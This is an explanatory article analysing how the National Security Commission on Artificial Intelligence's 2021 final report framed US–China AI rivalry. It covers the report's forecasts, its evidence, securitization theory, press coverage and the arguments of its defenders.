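# The US–China competition framing in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

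## The commission and the vocabulary of AI rivalry

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was an independent body of 15 members that advised the US government on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2019 to 2021. In their final report, of March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and they presented the rivalry as a contest between democratic and authoritarian values. Readers have disagreed ever since about whether the commissioners described a race that was already under way or helped to start one. The answer depends partly on dates, and partly on what people mean by a race and how an issue becomes a matter of national security.

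### Who the commissioners were and what Congress asked of them

Congress created the commission through the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, the annual defense policy law, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. According to the American Institute of Physics' science-policy news service, Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, was the key lawmaker behind the provision. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. According to the commission's own list of members, congressional committees filled 12 of the 15 seats, with both parties choosing, and the Departments of Defense and Commerce filled the other three. The commissioners began work in March 2019, sent Congress an interim report that November and approved the final report on 1 March 2021. The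 commission closed on 1 October 2021.

The commission's mandate already leaned toward competition. According to the preface of NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress told the commissioners to study AI in terms of national competitiveness and "the means to sustain technological advantage", along with international cooperation, research, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics and data standards. A commission with that mandate was always likely to write about who might take the advantage away. But because the mandate also included cooperation, the commissioners had some room to decide how much weight to give each part. Inside Defense, a trade publication, described the report as treating most of its subject "through the lens of competition with China".

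### Race talk before the report

The language of rivalry was several years old by then. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan that calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and aims to make China the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). That September President Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Simonite (2017) opened the Wired article *For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race* with Putin's remark.

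*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (Heeks and He, 2024) traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 Wired article by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer. Thompson and Bremmer themselves pointed further back, to an essay on the dangers of AI that Henry Kissinger had published in The Atlantic that May. By their account, talk of a new cold war arms race over AI was all over the US media by midsummer. The wider diplomatic mood also encouraged this language. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* describes near-daily invocations of the Cold War under Trump, as great power competition became the organizing principle of his foreign policy.

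Some people objected at the time, on grounds that also appear in later criticism of the commission. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepted that an AI arms race was coming but denied that it would be a two-way contest between the United States and China. It argued that AI is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, spreads through the whole economy and brings benefits mainly through wide use. Many countries would therefore compete over many military applications at once, with no clear line between civilian and military work.

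NSCAI's *Interim Report* (November 2019) stated, "We are in a strategic competition. AI will be at the center," and cited China's 2030 goal. The press used stronger language. Gizmodo reported that the panel had warned of the United States falling too far behind China and Russia in "the AI arms race".

The commissioners did not invent the vocabulary, which was in use before their report. It can still be argued that they took it from magazines and think tanks and gave it official standing, with proposals attached. The academic evidence is too thin to settle this. Heeks and He found 12 sources on Google Scholar that used "AI cold war" in 2019 and 24 in 2023. Both numbers are very small, and the increase could have many causes besides the commission.

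### Five terms that people run together

Framing a situation means stressing some of its features over others, which influences what responses seem reasonable. The commissioners tied China's 2030 goal to a strategy to "challenge America's military and economic position", which makes the goal look like a threat. It looks more like an industrial target if the reader stresses the economic growth China hoped the plan would bring.

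The term "AI race" describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them wins by getting ahead. Anyone who asks in what year China will catch up already assumes such a contest, but the meaning of "ahead" is less clear than the term suggests. In 2019 the commissioners set aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and concentrated on "narrow" systems for particular tasks. They too called AI a general-purpose technology, and compared their position to that of Americans in the late nineteenth century considering the effects of electricity. Countries gained or lost depending on how well they used electricity, but it is hard to say which country won a race for it, or when.

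An arms race is narrower. Each side builds up its weapons because the other does, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear warheads. A country can lead in translation software or medical imaging without taking part in an arms race.

Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to move faster and take less care because they fear losing their place. For example, a company might cut a month of safety tests because a competitor is about to launch. NSCAI warned in 2019 that some countries might lower their safety standards and adopt AI before it was ready. In the same document, it worried that "debate will paralyze AI development" and wrote of an ethical imperative to accelerate the fielding of safe and reliable systems. The commission evidently saw no contradiction, since it wanted to speed up the adoption of safe systems. A critic could reply that people in a hurry rarely recognize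 when their own system is unsafe.

The political scientist John Herz gave the last term, the security dilemma, its classical formulation in 1950. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen without ill will on either side, as long as each is uncertain of the other's intentions. Suppose US engineers build software that can find missile submarines. The Pentagon may want it purely for defense, but planners in Beijing cannot be sure of that, so they build more missiles, and both countries end up less secure. The commissioners described much the same danger in 2019, when they wrote that AI able to track previously invulnerable weapons could push states toward more aggressive postures.

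### From "AI race" to "AI cold war"

These distinctions matter because writers switch between the terms. Heeks and He separate "AI race" and "AI competition" from "AI arms race" and "AI cold war." In their account, the second pair adds military ideas and imagery and presents the other country as an external threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. It also evokes the rivalry between Washington and Moscow after 1945, which implies blocs and an eventual loser.

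Heeks and He note that the commissioners never used the phrase "AI cold war" in the final report, though they did stress the threat, including the military threat, from China's AI capabilities. The absence of the phrase doesn't show that the report avoided a cold war framing, and its discussion of competition isn't enough to show that it adopted one.

The two scholars sort the literature into writers who accept the idea of an AI cold war and writers who attack it. Those who accept it start from the fact that most AI is dual-use, meaning the same system can serve civilians and soldiers. They point to heavy military investment in both countries, to the People's Liberation Army's plans for "intelligentized" warfare, and to successive US administrations of both parties that ranked China as the greatest challenge to national security. Ideology also matters to them, because governments can use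 AI to watch and manage their own populations. A smaller group accepts that some of the security concerns are genuine but still thinks the rhetoric does harm.

Critics first argue that China's strength in AI is exaggerated. One of them, writing in 2024, counted 61 notable machine learning models from the United States and 15 from China. Others recall the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the first Cold War, when US officials based policy on Soviet leads that turned out to be fictional. Critics also usually argue that the framing benefits large US technology firms, which can cite China when they want lighter regulation or more public money. Heeks and He report that these writers often treat the report of the commission, which Schmidt chaired, as the standard statement of the industry's position. The scholar Jinghan Zeng finds that in China, by contrast, the central government itself uses security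 language about AI to mobilize local officials, companies and the public.

Another worry is that such rhetoric might bring on the conflict it predicts, discourage scientific collaboration and push other countries to choose sides. Thompson and Bremmer, whose article introduced the phrase, used it to warn that a permanent split between the two powers would leave more room for techno-authoritarianism, the use of digital technology for surveillance, censorship and political control.

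Heeks and He selected sources that use "AI cold war" or a similar term. Their sample could therefore easily miss analysts who take the rivalry seriously but dislike the metaphor, which makes the debate look more evenly split between believers and debunkers than it probably is. The review is good evidence of which arguments exist, but it is not evidence of how large China's capabilities were or what any particular official came to believe.

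### How an issue becomes a security issue

The militarized terms all treat AI as a matter of security, and a well-developed theory explains how such claims succeed or fail. In *Security* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, members of the Copenhagen School, used the term securitization for the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival and people then accept measures outside ordinary politics. Their central idea was that calling something a security threat is an act with effects of its own, like saying "I do" at a wedding.

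Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the parts of securitization theory. A "securitizing actor", usually a person or group with authority such as a minister or a military leader, says that a "referent object" faces an existential and urgent threat. The referent object is something with a claim to survive, often the state, but it can also be an economy, a form of government or a way of life. An audience must accept that the threat is existential and urgent before the authorities can justify exceptional measures, such as special powers or the suspension of civil rights.

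E-IR's textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory* works through the example of France after the Paris attacks of November 2015, which clearly shows every part of the theory. President François Hollande declared the country at war with an army of jihadists that had attacked France because it was "a country of liberty". He ordered border controls and a state of emergency, and the security forces then gained extra powers.

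The commission is harder to classify. Its members could only advise, so they resemble what E-IR calls functional actors, such as think tanks and journalists, who influence how a threat is described but lack the power to move it outside normal politics. Yet Congress had appointed most of them to give this advice, and they also supplied draft laws and executive orders. They did name what was at stake, writing in 2019 of "the future of our national security and economy". It is less clear that they claimed a threat to survival. Much of the interim report concerns America's military superiority and its place as the world's leading innovator, and a country can survive losing both. But the commissioners also wrote that if rivals pulled ahead, the alliances that had prevented great-power war for 70 years could be at risk, which is much closer to a threat to survival.

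Even a forceful claim of existential threat is only a securitizing move because, in the words of the 1998 book, "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". This test is imprecise. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a scholarly review of the theory, collects complaints that its founders never explained how an observer can recognize acceptance. One proposal is to look for a change in policy, but policies change by degrees. Audiences also disagree. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which gave him a formal mandate without moral support. The commission's most important audience was Congress and the President. A vote for more research money would show that lawmakers liked a proposal, but not by itself that they believed the nation's survival was in danger or that they had left ordinary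 politics behind.

Another limit of the theory, according to Guo and Zhang (2026) in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, is that it explains how AI reached the security agenda but much less about what governments do next. In their map of which words occur together in official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, "safety" in the US documents was closest to "robustness" and "reliability", while the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability". The texts are mostly about governing AI, so they would include little of what defense planners say. Still, the result is a reason to check what officials did before drawing conclusions from how they talked.

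Calling a threat "securitized" also does not settle whether it is real. E-IR notes that scholars who study how leaders securitized the Islamic State group do not deny that it carried out attacks. Some critics of the Copenhagen School argue that certain dangers, including climate change, ought to be securitized because nothing else will mobilize enough resources. A defender of the commission could accept the label and make the same argument about China and AI.

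That defender belongs to one of three camps in the dispute over the final report. The second says the commissioners helped create the race they warned of, and the third accepts the rivalry with China but rejects the race metaphor. The camps disagree over whether the commission was right about China, whether its report turned US AI policy into security policy, whether talk of a race makes AI development less careful, and whether the division between democracies and authoritarian states is accurate.

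## What the final report says about China

The commissioners give their central warning about China in at least four places in the final report. The wording is stronger in some places than in others, so the report has no single forecast, and how alarmed the commissioners seem depends on the passage.

### Four versions of one forecast

The best-known version of the report's claim about China is in the executive summary, which sets out NSCAI's whole case in eight pages. The introduction states the claim more bluntly, and chapter 9, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, states it more mildly. Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* describes where China already stood and gives no probabilities.

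| Part of the report | Wording | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs' letter | China is "an AI peer in many areas" | A claim about 2021 |
| Executive summary | China is able to surpass the United States in the next decade "if current trends do not change" | A claim about capacity, with a condition |
| Introduction | The United States "will likely lose" its lead if it does not act | Better than even odds, given inaction |
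| Chapter 9 | China has "a reasonable chance" of overtaking in the coming decade | A serious possibility, perhaps well under half |

All four claims can be true at once. In the executive summary, the commissioners credited China with the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States, which describes what China could do but not how likely it is to do it. The introduction and chapter 9 do address likelihood, but only the introduction assumes that the United States fails to act. The commissioners gave no numbers, but suppose, as an illustration, that there is an even chance that Washington acts, and that China has a 60 percent chance of overtaking if it doesn't and a 10 percent chance if it does. The United States then "will likely lose" its lead if it doesn't act, while China's overall chance is 35 percent, which most people would call reasonable.

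The commission also left the forecast's conditions vague. It did not say which "current trends" it meant, so nobody can check whether they changed. By March 2021 the United States had arguably begun to act, since Congress, according to NSCAI's *Preface*, had adopted a number of the commission's recommendations in the defense act for fiscal year 2021. The prize also varies, from being the "world's leader in AI" in one passage to being the "leading center of AI innovation" in another. A country could produce the most research without having the best chips or making the most use of either, so whether the forecast held depends partly on which version is tested.

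In the executive summary, the commissioners separately warned that the US armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade if they did not adopt AI faster. Whether this happens depends heavily on how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI, because China could remain second in AI research and still put AI into its forces sooner.

### The evidence for the forecast

In chapter 9, the final report conceded that the leading indexes of AI progress "generally place the United States ahead of China", but said the gap was closing quickly. It said that Chinese firms had made advances in language processing and facial recognition, built 5G networks around the world and opened research labs in the United States, and that Chinese researchers were writing papers that moved the field forward. These examples are decent evidence of China's strength but weaker evidence of how fast the gap was closing.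 The same measurement at two dates would be better evidence of that.

In its source notes, NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) supports the American lead by citing the Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, two studies of AI talent and a web seminar held by MERICS, a German research institute on China. For China's "reasonable chance" it cites three items, including a CNBC story and a March 2019 article in MIT Technology Review whose headline suggested that China might overtake the United States with the best AI research in two years. The commissioners approved the final report in March 2021, two years after that article, and still put the United States ahead.

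The third item was a paper by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and Schmidt himself. The commissioners cited only this paper for the draft's claim that China was already a peer in "some areas". In the letter that Schmidt and Work signed, "some areas" became "many areas".

This is a thin basis for a ten-year forecast. There is better evidence in another of the draft's notes. At the 2019 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's oldest, China had more papers submitted and accepted than any other country. The Allen Institute for AI expected China to pass the United States in its share of the most-cited papers by 2025. These claims are measurable, but they are only about papers. The commissioners may also have worked with classified material that they could not cite, but outsiders have no way to judge it.

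Much of the remaining evidence in the draft concerns China's effort, which does not guarantee success. Besides its 2030 plan, China had state subsidies, "national champion" firms such as Huawei and Baidu, and programs to acquire foreign knowledge through recruitment, investment and espionage. The commissioners summed this up by calling China "organized, resourced, and determined".

### The argument step by step

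The commissioners never laid out their reasoning about China as a formal argument, but its steps are easy to recover.

1. AI is a source of national power, both economic and military.
2. The United States leads China in AI, but the lead is narrow and shrinking.
3. Countries that move first in AI gain advantages that latecomers struggle to undo.
4. An authoritarian party that threatens American interests governs China.
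5. So the US government must organize to win the competition.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the second rests on the evidence above. The urgency comes mainly from the third, because a Chinese lead would be only a nuisance if a country that fell behind in AI could catch up in a few years at moderate cost. NSCAI wrote in the conclusion to the executive summary that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages".

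The January draft explains how a first mover in AI could keep its advantage. A platform with more users collects more data, the data improve its algorithms, and better algorithms attract more users, until a few companies dominate. This describes search engines and online shopping fairly well, but it applies much less obviously to a navy, or to a hospital that uses AI to read scans. The commissioners Schmidt and Work also gave a reason to doubt the advantage when they described AI as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", because followers catch up when a technology spreads rapidly. The commissioners could reply that only the ordinary tools spread, while the biggest breakthroughs need computing power and data that few companies or states can afford, a concern which also appears in the letter. That reply would limit the first-mover advantage to a small part of AI, but the commissioners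 claimed it for AI in general.

In the conclusion to the January draft introduction, the commissioners wrote that whoever "translates AI developments into applications first will have the advantage". This implies that a country gains the advantage by using AI well, whoever invented it. The March report's sentence about advances that build on themselves puts more weight on invention.

The fourth premise, which the commissioners stated frankly, turns an economic rivalry into a security problem. After listing China's achievements in chapter 9, they wrote, "None of this would concern us from a national security perspective," except that China has a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests. So they considered China's skill at AI a danger only because of its government. They would presumably have treated the same achievements by Japan as a commercial matter.

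It is less clear whether the exception rests more on China's form of government or on its threat to American interests. Vietnam is also a single-party state, and hardly anyone in Washington worries about Vietnamese software, which suggests that the threat matters more. Diplomacy might reduce that threat if it comes from China's conduct, but if it follows from the nature of the regime, it will last as long as the regime does. The final report does not separate these two possibilities, although the difference affects how much to expect from talks with Beijing.

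The conclusion also depends on the commissioners' belief that American firms and universities would lose if the government left them alone. In the draft they called a "fully-distributed approach" a losing strategy, though in chapter 9 they denied wanting a five-year plan or a state-directed economy. They were vaguer about what winning would mean. Part II of the report is titled "Winning the Technology Competition", and Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win", but the clearest target set against China in the executive summary is to stay "at least two generations ahead" of it in advanced chips, a lead the United States would have to maintain indefinitely.

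### The "values competition"

The fourth premise also has a moral side. "The AI competition is also a values competition," Schmidt and Work wrote in their letter. They called China's use of AI at home "a chilling precedent" for anyone who cherishes individual liberty, and said its use of AI for repression and surveillance was increasingly reaching abroad. In the introduction to the January draft, the commissioners tied the future of AI to an "enduring contest" between authoritarian and democratic systems, and cited the surveillance of China's Uyghur minority as a sign of what other authoritarian governments might do.

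In the same introduction, however, the commissioners wrote that technology has no ideology of its own, and that as surveillance tools spread to most governments, states will differ mainly in how they use them and under what rules. They admitted that more than half of the world's advanced democracies use AI surveillance, a figure for which the draft cites a 2019 study by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They thought such systems could serve legitimate purposes and be compatible with the rule of law, but could "tip the scales" in countries already drifting away from it. They applied the same standard to the US government, writing in the executive summary that it "must earn" trust by protecting privacy and giving people harmed by its AI a way to seek redress.

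Chapter 15, *A Favorable International Technology Order*, has a different emphasis. It divides the "authoritarian challenge" into five parts, the first of which is competition with American and Western technology firms for global market share. Losing customers to Huawei may hurt American prosperity, but calling that a challenge to democracy requires further argument. The other four parts are that authoritarian governments may use digital tools to tighten their control, that elected governments may misuse the same tools, that China has leverage over countries that rely on its infrastructure, and that democratic allies may split.

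The commissioners also wrote in chapter 15 that China uses digital development to "export authoritarianism". This is in tension with their point that rules matter more than equipment. If they were right about the rules, a democracy with strong courts could buy Chinese cameras and stay a democracy, and a dictator could do plenty of harm with American ones. Their best reply is in the draft, where they argued that control of another country's networks would let Beijing collect data and apply pressure whatever the local laws were. But that argument is about leverage, and it would apply to any foreign supplier under a hostile government's control. However well the division into democratic and authoritarian AI fits the facts, it was useful to the commissioners because their main proposal in the chapter was a coalition of like-minded countries to offer alternatives to Chinese technology.

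### The passages that pull the other way

On the first page of the executive summary, NSCAI stated that "the race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon". This is odd because it rejects the comparison to the space race but still describes AI competition as a race. The commissioners also said that AI is "not even comparable" to electricity, an analogy they had used in 2019. They then quoted Thomas Edison on electricity to explain AI.

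The commission gave its reason in the January draft. The Soviet Union and the United States ran the space race in "parallel lanes", with separate research and hardly any trade between them. American and Chinese AI researchers write papers together and move between the two countries, and their companies share suppliers, investors and customers. An American policy that hurts Chinese AI can therefore hurt American AI too.

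The commissioners argued against a full break, or decoupling. In chapter 9 they wrote that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". A broad break could deprive American universities of scarce talent and cut companies off from efficient supply chains, markets and capital. They proposed "targeted disentanglement" instead, meaning restrictions on a few sectors that are critical to security. They did not say precisely what would be restricted, and the phrase can be applied broadly, but anyone who uses it is committed to justifying each restriction separately.

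The commissioners also wanted two sets of regular talks with Beijing. The blueprint to chapter 9, a list of actions for government departments, describes a high-level science and technology dialogue led by the State Department, working with the White House science office. The two governments would look for joint projects on climate change, public health and natural disasters. They would also discuss their disputes over data privacy, supply chains, technical standards and intellectual property, and draw up a roadmap with milestones for settling them. The commissioners suggested exchanging personnel and sharing data, on condition that access was reciprocal, and named lead agencies, such as the National Institutes of Health for health care. They wanted the United States to pursue all this "from a position of strength", while investing at home and working more closely with allies.

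The other set of talks, a strategic security dialogue, would deal with misunderstandings that could start or widen a war. The commissioners wanted to keep it on a separate track so that changes in the wider relationship would not interrupt it. Chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, gives the details. The commissioners noted that China had resisted such talks for nearly a decade, but that Chinese experts had recently taken an active part in unofficial discussions about the safety of military AI. They hoped that formal talks might eventually lead to an agreement on how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles should behave near one another, modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The two sides might also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems to stop them from escalating a conflict without a human decision.

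In chapter 4, the commissioners suggested that the United States might share with Russia and China some safeguards that stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon. As a precedent, they cited permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized arming of a nuclear weapon, which the United States shared with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. They made the suggestion cautiously because they weren't sure that AI has an equivalent that would make a system safer without also making it a better weapon.

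The commissioners express little trust in America's competitors in the chapter, however. They found "little evidence" that these countries test autonomous weapons as rigorously as the Pentagon does. They opposed a global ban on such weapons, partly because they thought nobody could verify compliance and Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones". They still wanted both countries to pledge that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, though they admitted that nobody could verify that pledge either. If Russia and China refused, the commissioners wanted the United States to mount an international pressure campaign against them.

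The commissioners defended the nuclear pledge as a response to "a classic prisoner's dilemma", on the ground that each country has less reason to automate its nuclear forces if it is confident that the others won't. But they were describing something closer to what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so an unverifiable promise changes nothing. Talks can therefore achieve much more in an assurance game, but the commissioners never settled which of the two they thought the AI competition as a whole was.

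The commission also promoted its competitive proposals more strongly than its cooperative ones. In the blueprint for chapter 9, it drafted a six-page executive order to create a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, but it drafted no such order for the talks with China.

### What the press repeated in March 2021

Most of the coverage relied on the executive summary and the chairs' letter. ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* quotes the forecast word for word, including its condition, as does ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*, apart from a typing error. AlterNet's *National Security Commission warns the US is not prepared* (2021) repeats, from CNBC, Schmidt's line that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and the possibility of China becoming "the world's A.I. superpower".

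Other outlets made the forecast stronger. The headline of Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) turned the report's statement about China's capacity into a prediction, although the article quoted the original sentence. The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* said China "could likely soon replace" the United States as the leader, where the report gave a decade. The Washington Times (2021) wrote of the risk of "getting left behind in China's dust" and quoted the letter on the need to win. VentureBeat reported that the United States could lose its military technical superiority to China within a decade, but left out the condition about how fast the armed forces adopt AI.

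The admission about the indexes got a little more attention than one might expect. Lamberth and Rasser (2021), two analysts at CNAS, wrote that the United States was still ahead but that the gap was shrinking rapidly. The proposals for cooperation got much less attention. VentureBeat was among the few general outlets to mention a dialogue with China. The clearest exception came from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper with an obvious interest in the subject. *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, by Jodi Xu Klein, opened with the advice to compete head-on without decoupling completely and later quoted the passage about "targeted disentanglement".

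The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* focused on the report's warnings about escalation, and noted that a group of arms control experts had raised similar concerns with commission representatives the previous November. At a CNAS (2021) event on 5 March, moderator Paul Scharre's first question was about the chapter containing those warnings.

The report runs to 756 pages, and its executive summary, the part that busy people read, omits most of the passages that qualify its account of China. The summary includes the nuclear pledge and a line about discussing crisis stability with competitors. It leaves out the indexes that put the United States ahead, the statement that Chinese progress would be no security concern under another regime, the figure on surveillance in democracies, the phrase "targeted disentanglement" and the science and technology dialogue.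 Even a reporter who summarized it faithfully would have produced a more one-sided account of China than the full text supports.

The general public may not have noticed the final report. According to The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, the national media paid its release "scant attention", while senior officials of both parties read the report closely and admired it because it supported what they already believed about China.

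## The case for the commission's framing

The commission's defenders think the officials who admired the final report were right about China. Schmidt, Work and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, made the case in Congress and at public events. Martijn Rasser at CNAS and Graham Allison, who had written with Schmidt on the subject in 2020, supported them. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and Bajraktari continued its work through the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a privately funded nonprofit. The defenders make four main arguments, some of which require a much bigger American lead than others.

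### China's own plans

The simplest defense is that the Chinese government announced the rivalry itself, so Americans who name it are only describing it. *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an August 2020 Belfer Center essay by Allison and Schmidt, lists China's targets. Besides its goal for 2030, China wanted an AI industry "in line" with the most advanced countries by 2020 and a "world-leading" level in some fields by 2025. In their account, China's "Sputnik moment" came in 2016, when a program from Google's DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, after which Xi Jinping decided that his country had to lead. An earlier version, *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, listed only Allison as its author and thanked a technology leader who had asked for anonymity.

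CNAS's *Steering in the Right Direction in the Military-Technical Revolution* (2021) quotes a Chinese defense executive who compared AI in future wars to the brain in the human body. It also describes a People's Liberation Army contest for algorithms to direct joint forces in a fight over a disputed island, which Work and his co-authors took to mean Taiwan.

Defenders have sometimes overstated the evidence. CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) said China had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2025, but the target for that year covered only some fields.

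A critic can answer that an industrial target is not a challenge to anyone. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, the Union of Concerned Scientists says the competition narrative has made cooperation with China anathema to many people in the US government and AI industry.

Allison and Schmidt would agree that the ends differ, which is part of their worry. They think the Communist Party wants AI above all to govern 1.4 billion people, a use in which the United States "has rightly chosen not to compete". A government that believes its survival depends on a technology will pursue it hard, whether or not it thinks it is in a race. This is a good reply to anyone who calls the rivalry imaginary, but it also somewhat weakens the original argument. If Beijing mainly wants control at home, its AI plans are weaker evidence of designs on the United States.

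On cooperation, defenders can point to the two sets of talks the commissioners proposed. In *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, Schmidt (2021) also told senators that the United States should keep cooperating with China "in areas of mutual interest". Allison and Schmidt had gone further. They recalled that in 1945 President Truman asked his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, to consider sharing the atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union. They then asked whether Washington should explore something similar with Beijing, even developing military AI together, which is bolder than anything most opponents of the race metaphor have suggested.

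The two governments have done much less than the commission advised. They held their last official dialogue on AI in May 2024, and Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one only in May 2026 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Defenders can fairly say that the commission is not to blame if governments ignored its advice.

### The military argument

The military argument depends mostly on what AI can do, so someone who doubts that China means harm might still accept it. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told two House subcommittees that a machine which perceives, evaluates and acts faster than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military. If so, a country that falls behind in commercial AI will have trouble matching its rivals' weapons. They warned that human operators could not keep up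 with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile raids without AI of their own. Schmidt had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that AI would cut the time for decisions from minutes to seconds. He cited Azerbaijan's use of drones to defeat air defenses and armored forces in Nagorno-Karabakh as an early example of what US forces would soon face.

Allison and Schmidt explain the advantage with a model that fighter pilots use. A pilot observes, orients, decides and acts, and whoever completes this loop first wins. They argue that if software completes it many times faster than a person, it becomes irresponsible to send a human pilot against it.

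They also think the country leading in AI will be the first to learn which existing weapons AI has made obsolete. Their example is from 1914, when one German submarine sank three British armored cruisers in a morning, after Britain had already spent its money on a battle fleet. They say Germany understood submarines because it led in developing them. But Britain had more submarines than Germany when the war began, and British admirals misjudged what the technology could do. The example is a reason to experiment with new weapons, but it doesn't show that a country must be first to develop them.

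The argument from machine speed has a similar limit. A navy attacked by a drone swarm needs defenses that work, and it matters much less whether its country has the world's best AI laboratory. The argument therefore supports keeping up with China. To justify the goal of winning, the commissioners also needed their claim about first-mover advantages.

The most serious objection is that if both sides automate for speed, a software error could start a battle before any officer understands what is happening. The commissioners also saw this danger, which is why they wanted humans to keep control of nuclear weapons. They also proposed that the Departments of Defense and Energy work on how to verify arms control for AI weapons. Engineers would look for ways to assure another country that an autonomous weapon works as intended without revealing how the military would use it. This proposal suggests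 that the commissioners cared about more than racing. Still, they gave the armed forces until 2025 to be ready for AI warfare, while their summary of the verification proposal has no date.

### Why the defenders wanted an alarm

The defenders' third argument is that Washington, like other governments, moves slowly and acts only when it sees a deadline. In their letter, Schmidt and Work cited a dilemma Kissinger had described, in which leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and have often lost that freedom by the time they know enough. On this view, anyone who waits for proof that China has overtaken the United States will get it too late to use it. Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, reports Schmidt's fear that Americans would ask in 10 or 20 years, "How could we have missed this?"

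Work was impatient because he had been thinking about these problems since 2014 and had seen little progress, according to *Can the US win the AI race with China?* (Malloy, 2021). In *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), a discussion at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Bajraktari recalled that Congress had understood the importance of time, partly because technology executives, including Schmidt, kept telling lawmakers that a powerful technology was coming.

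Rasser and his colleague Megan Lamberth made a more practical version of the argument in Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They valued the final report as the start of a national strategy for technology as a whole that would bring together policies different parts of the government had handled separately. They pointed out that the commissioners had called immigration reform a "national security imperative". With that framing, a senator who would otherwise never vote for more visas might do so to compete with China.

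Allison and Schmidt openly wanted to "sound an alarm". They said that Americans had to recognize a serious competitor "to get our competitive juices flowing", and that marathon runners go faster in a race than alone. SCSP was even more open about its aim in *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), which it modeled on NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that set out US strategy for the Cold War. It said that the purpose of NSC-68 had inspired its own, and quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson's explanation that the paper was meant to "so bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" that the president could make a decision and see it carried out.

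Bludgeoning people with warnings rewards exaggeration, and officials who believe an exaggerated threat may waste money and take needless risks. In the preface to SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote of "a long history of misguided anxiety in American life" about whether a free society can compete with central planning. They drew confidence from that history, but it also gives readers reason to be suspicious of new warnings, including theirs.

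The commissioners' best reply is that an alarming claim can be accurate and that people can hurry without being careless. Schmidt and colleagues told the House that if AI systems do not work as designed, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. On this argument, testing is part of moving fast. That is persuasive for software that fails often and visibly, but less so for a flaw that appears only in a crisis, because nobody would have noticed it in time to stop buying the system.

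### Who writes the rules

The remaining argument is that whoever leads in AI will write its rules, so democracies should lead. Schmidt told senators that technological leadership "enables us to set standards" for the responsible use of the technologies. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari hoped that if America invested in AI according to its values, it and its allies would "continue to shape the world for the good of all humankind".

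The defenders have a plausible account of how this would work. Companies in the leading country build the platforms and networks, other countries adopt them, and the builders' choices about privacy, access and censorship spread with the product. If the United States lost the competition, SCSP wrote, even some US allies might be subject to the Chinese leverage that had worried the commissioners, and Chinese platforms might shape public debate around the world with algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect. SCSP offered this scenario to illustrate the stakes and gave no probability for it, but it explains why the defenders do not see market share as a purely commercial matter.

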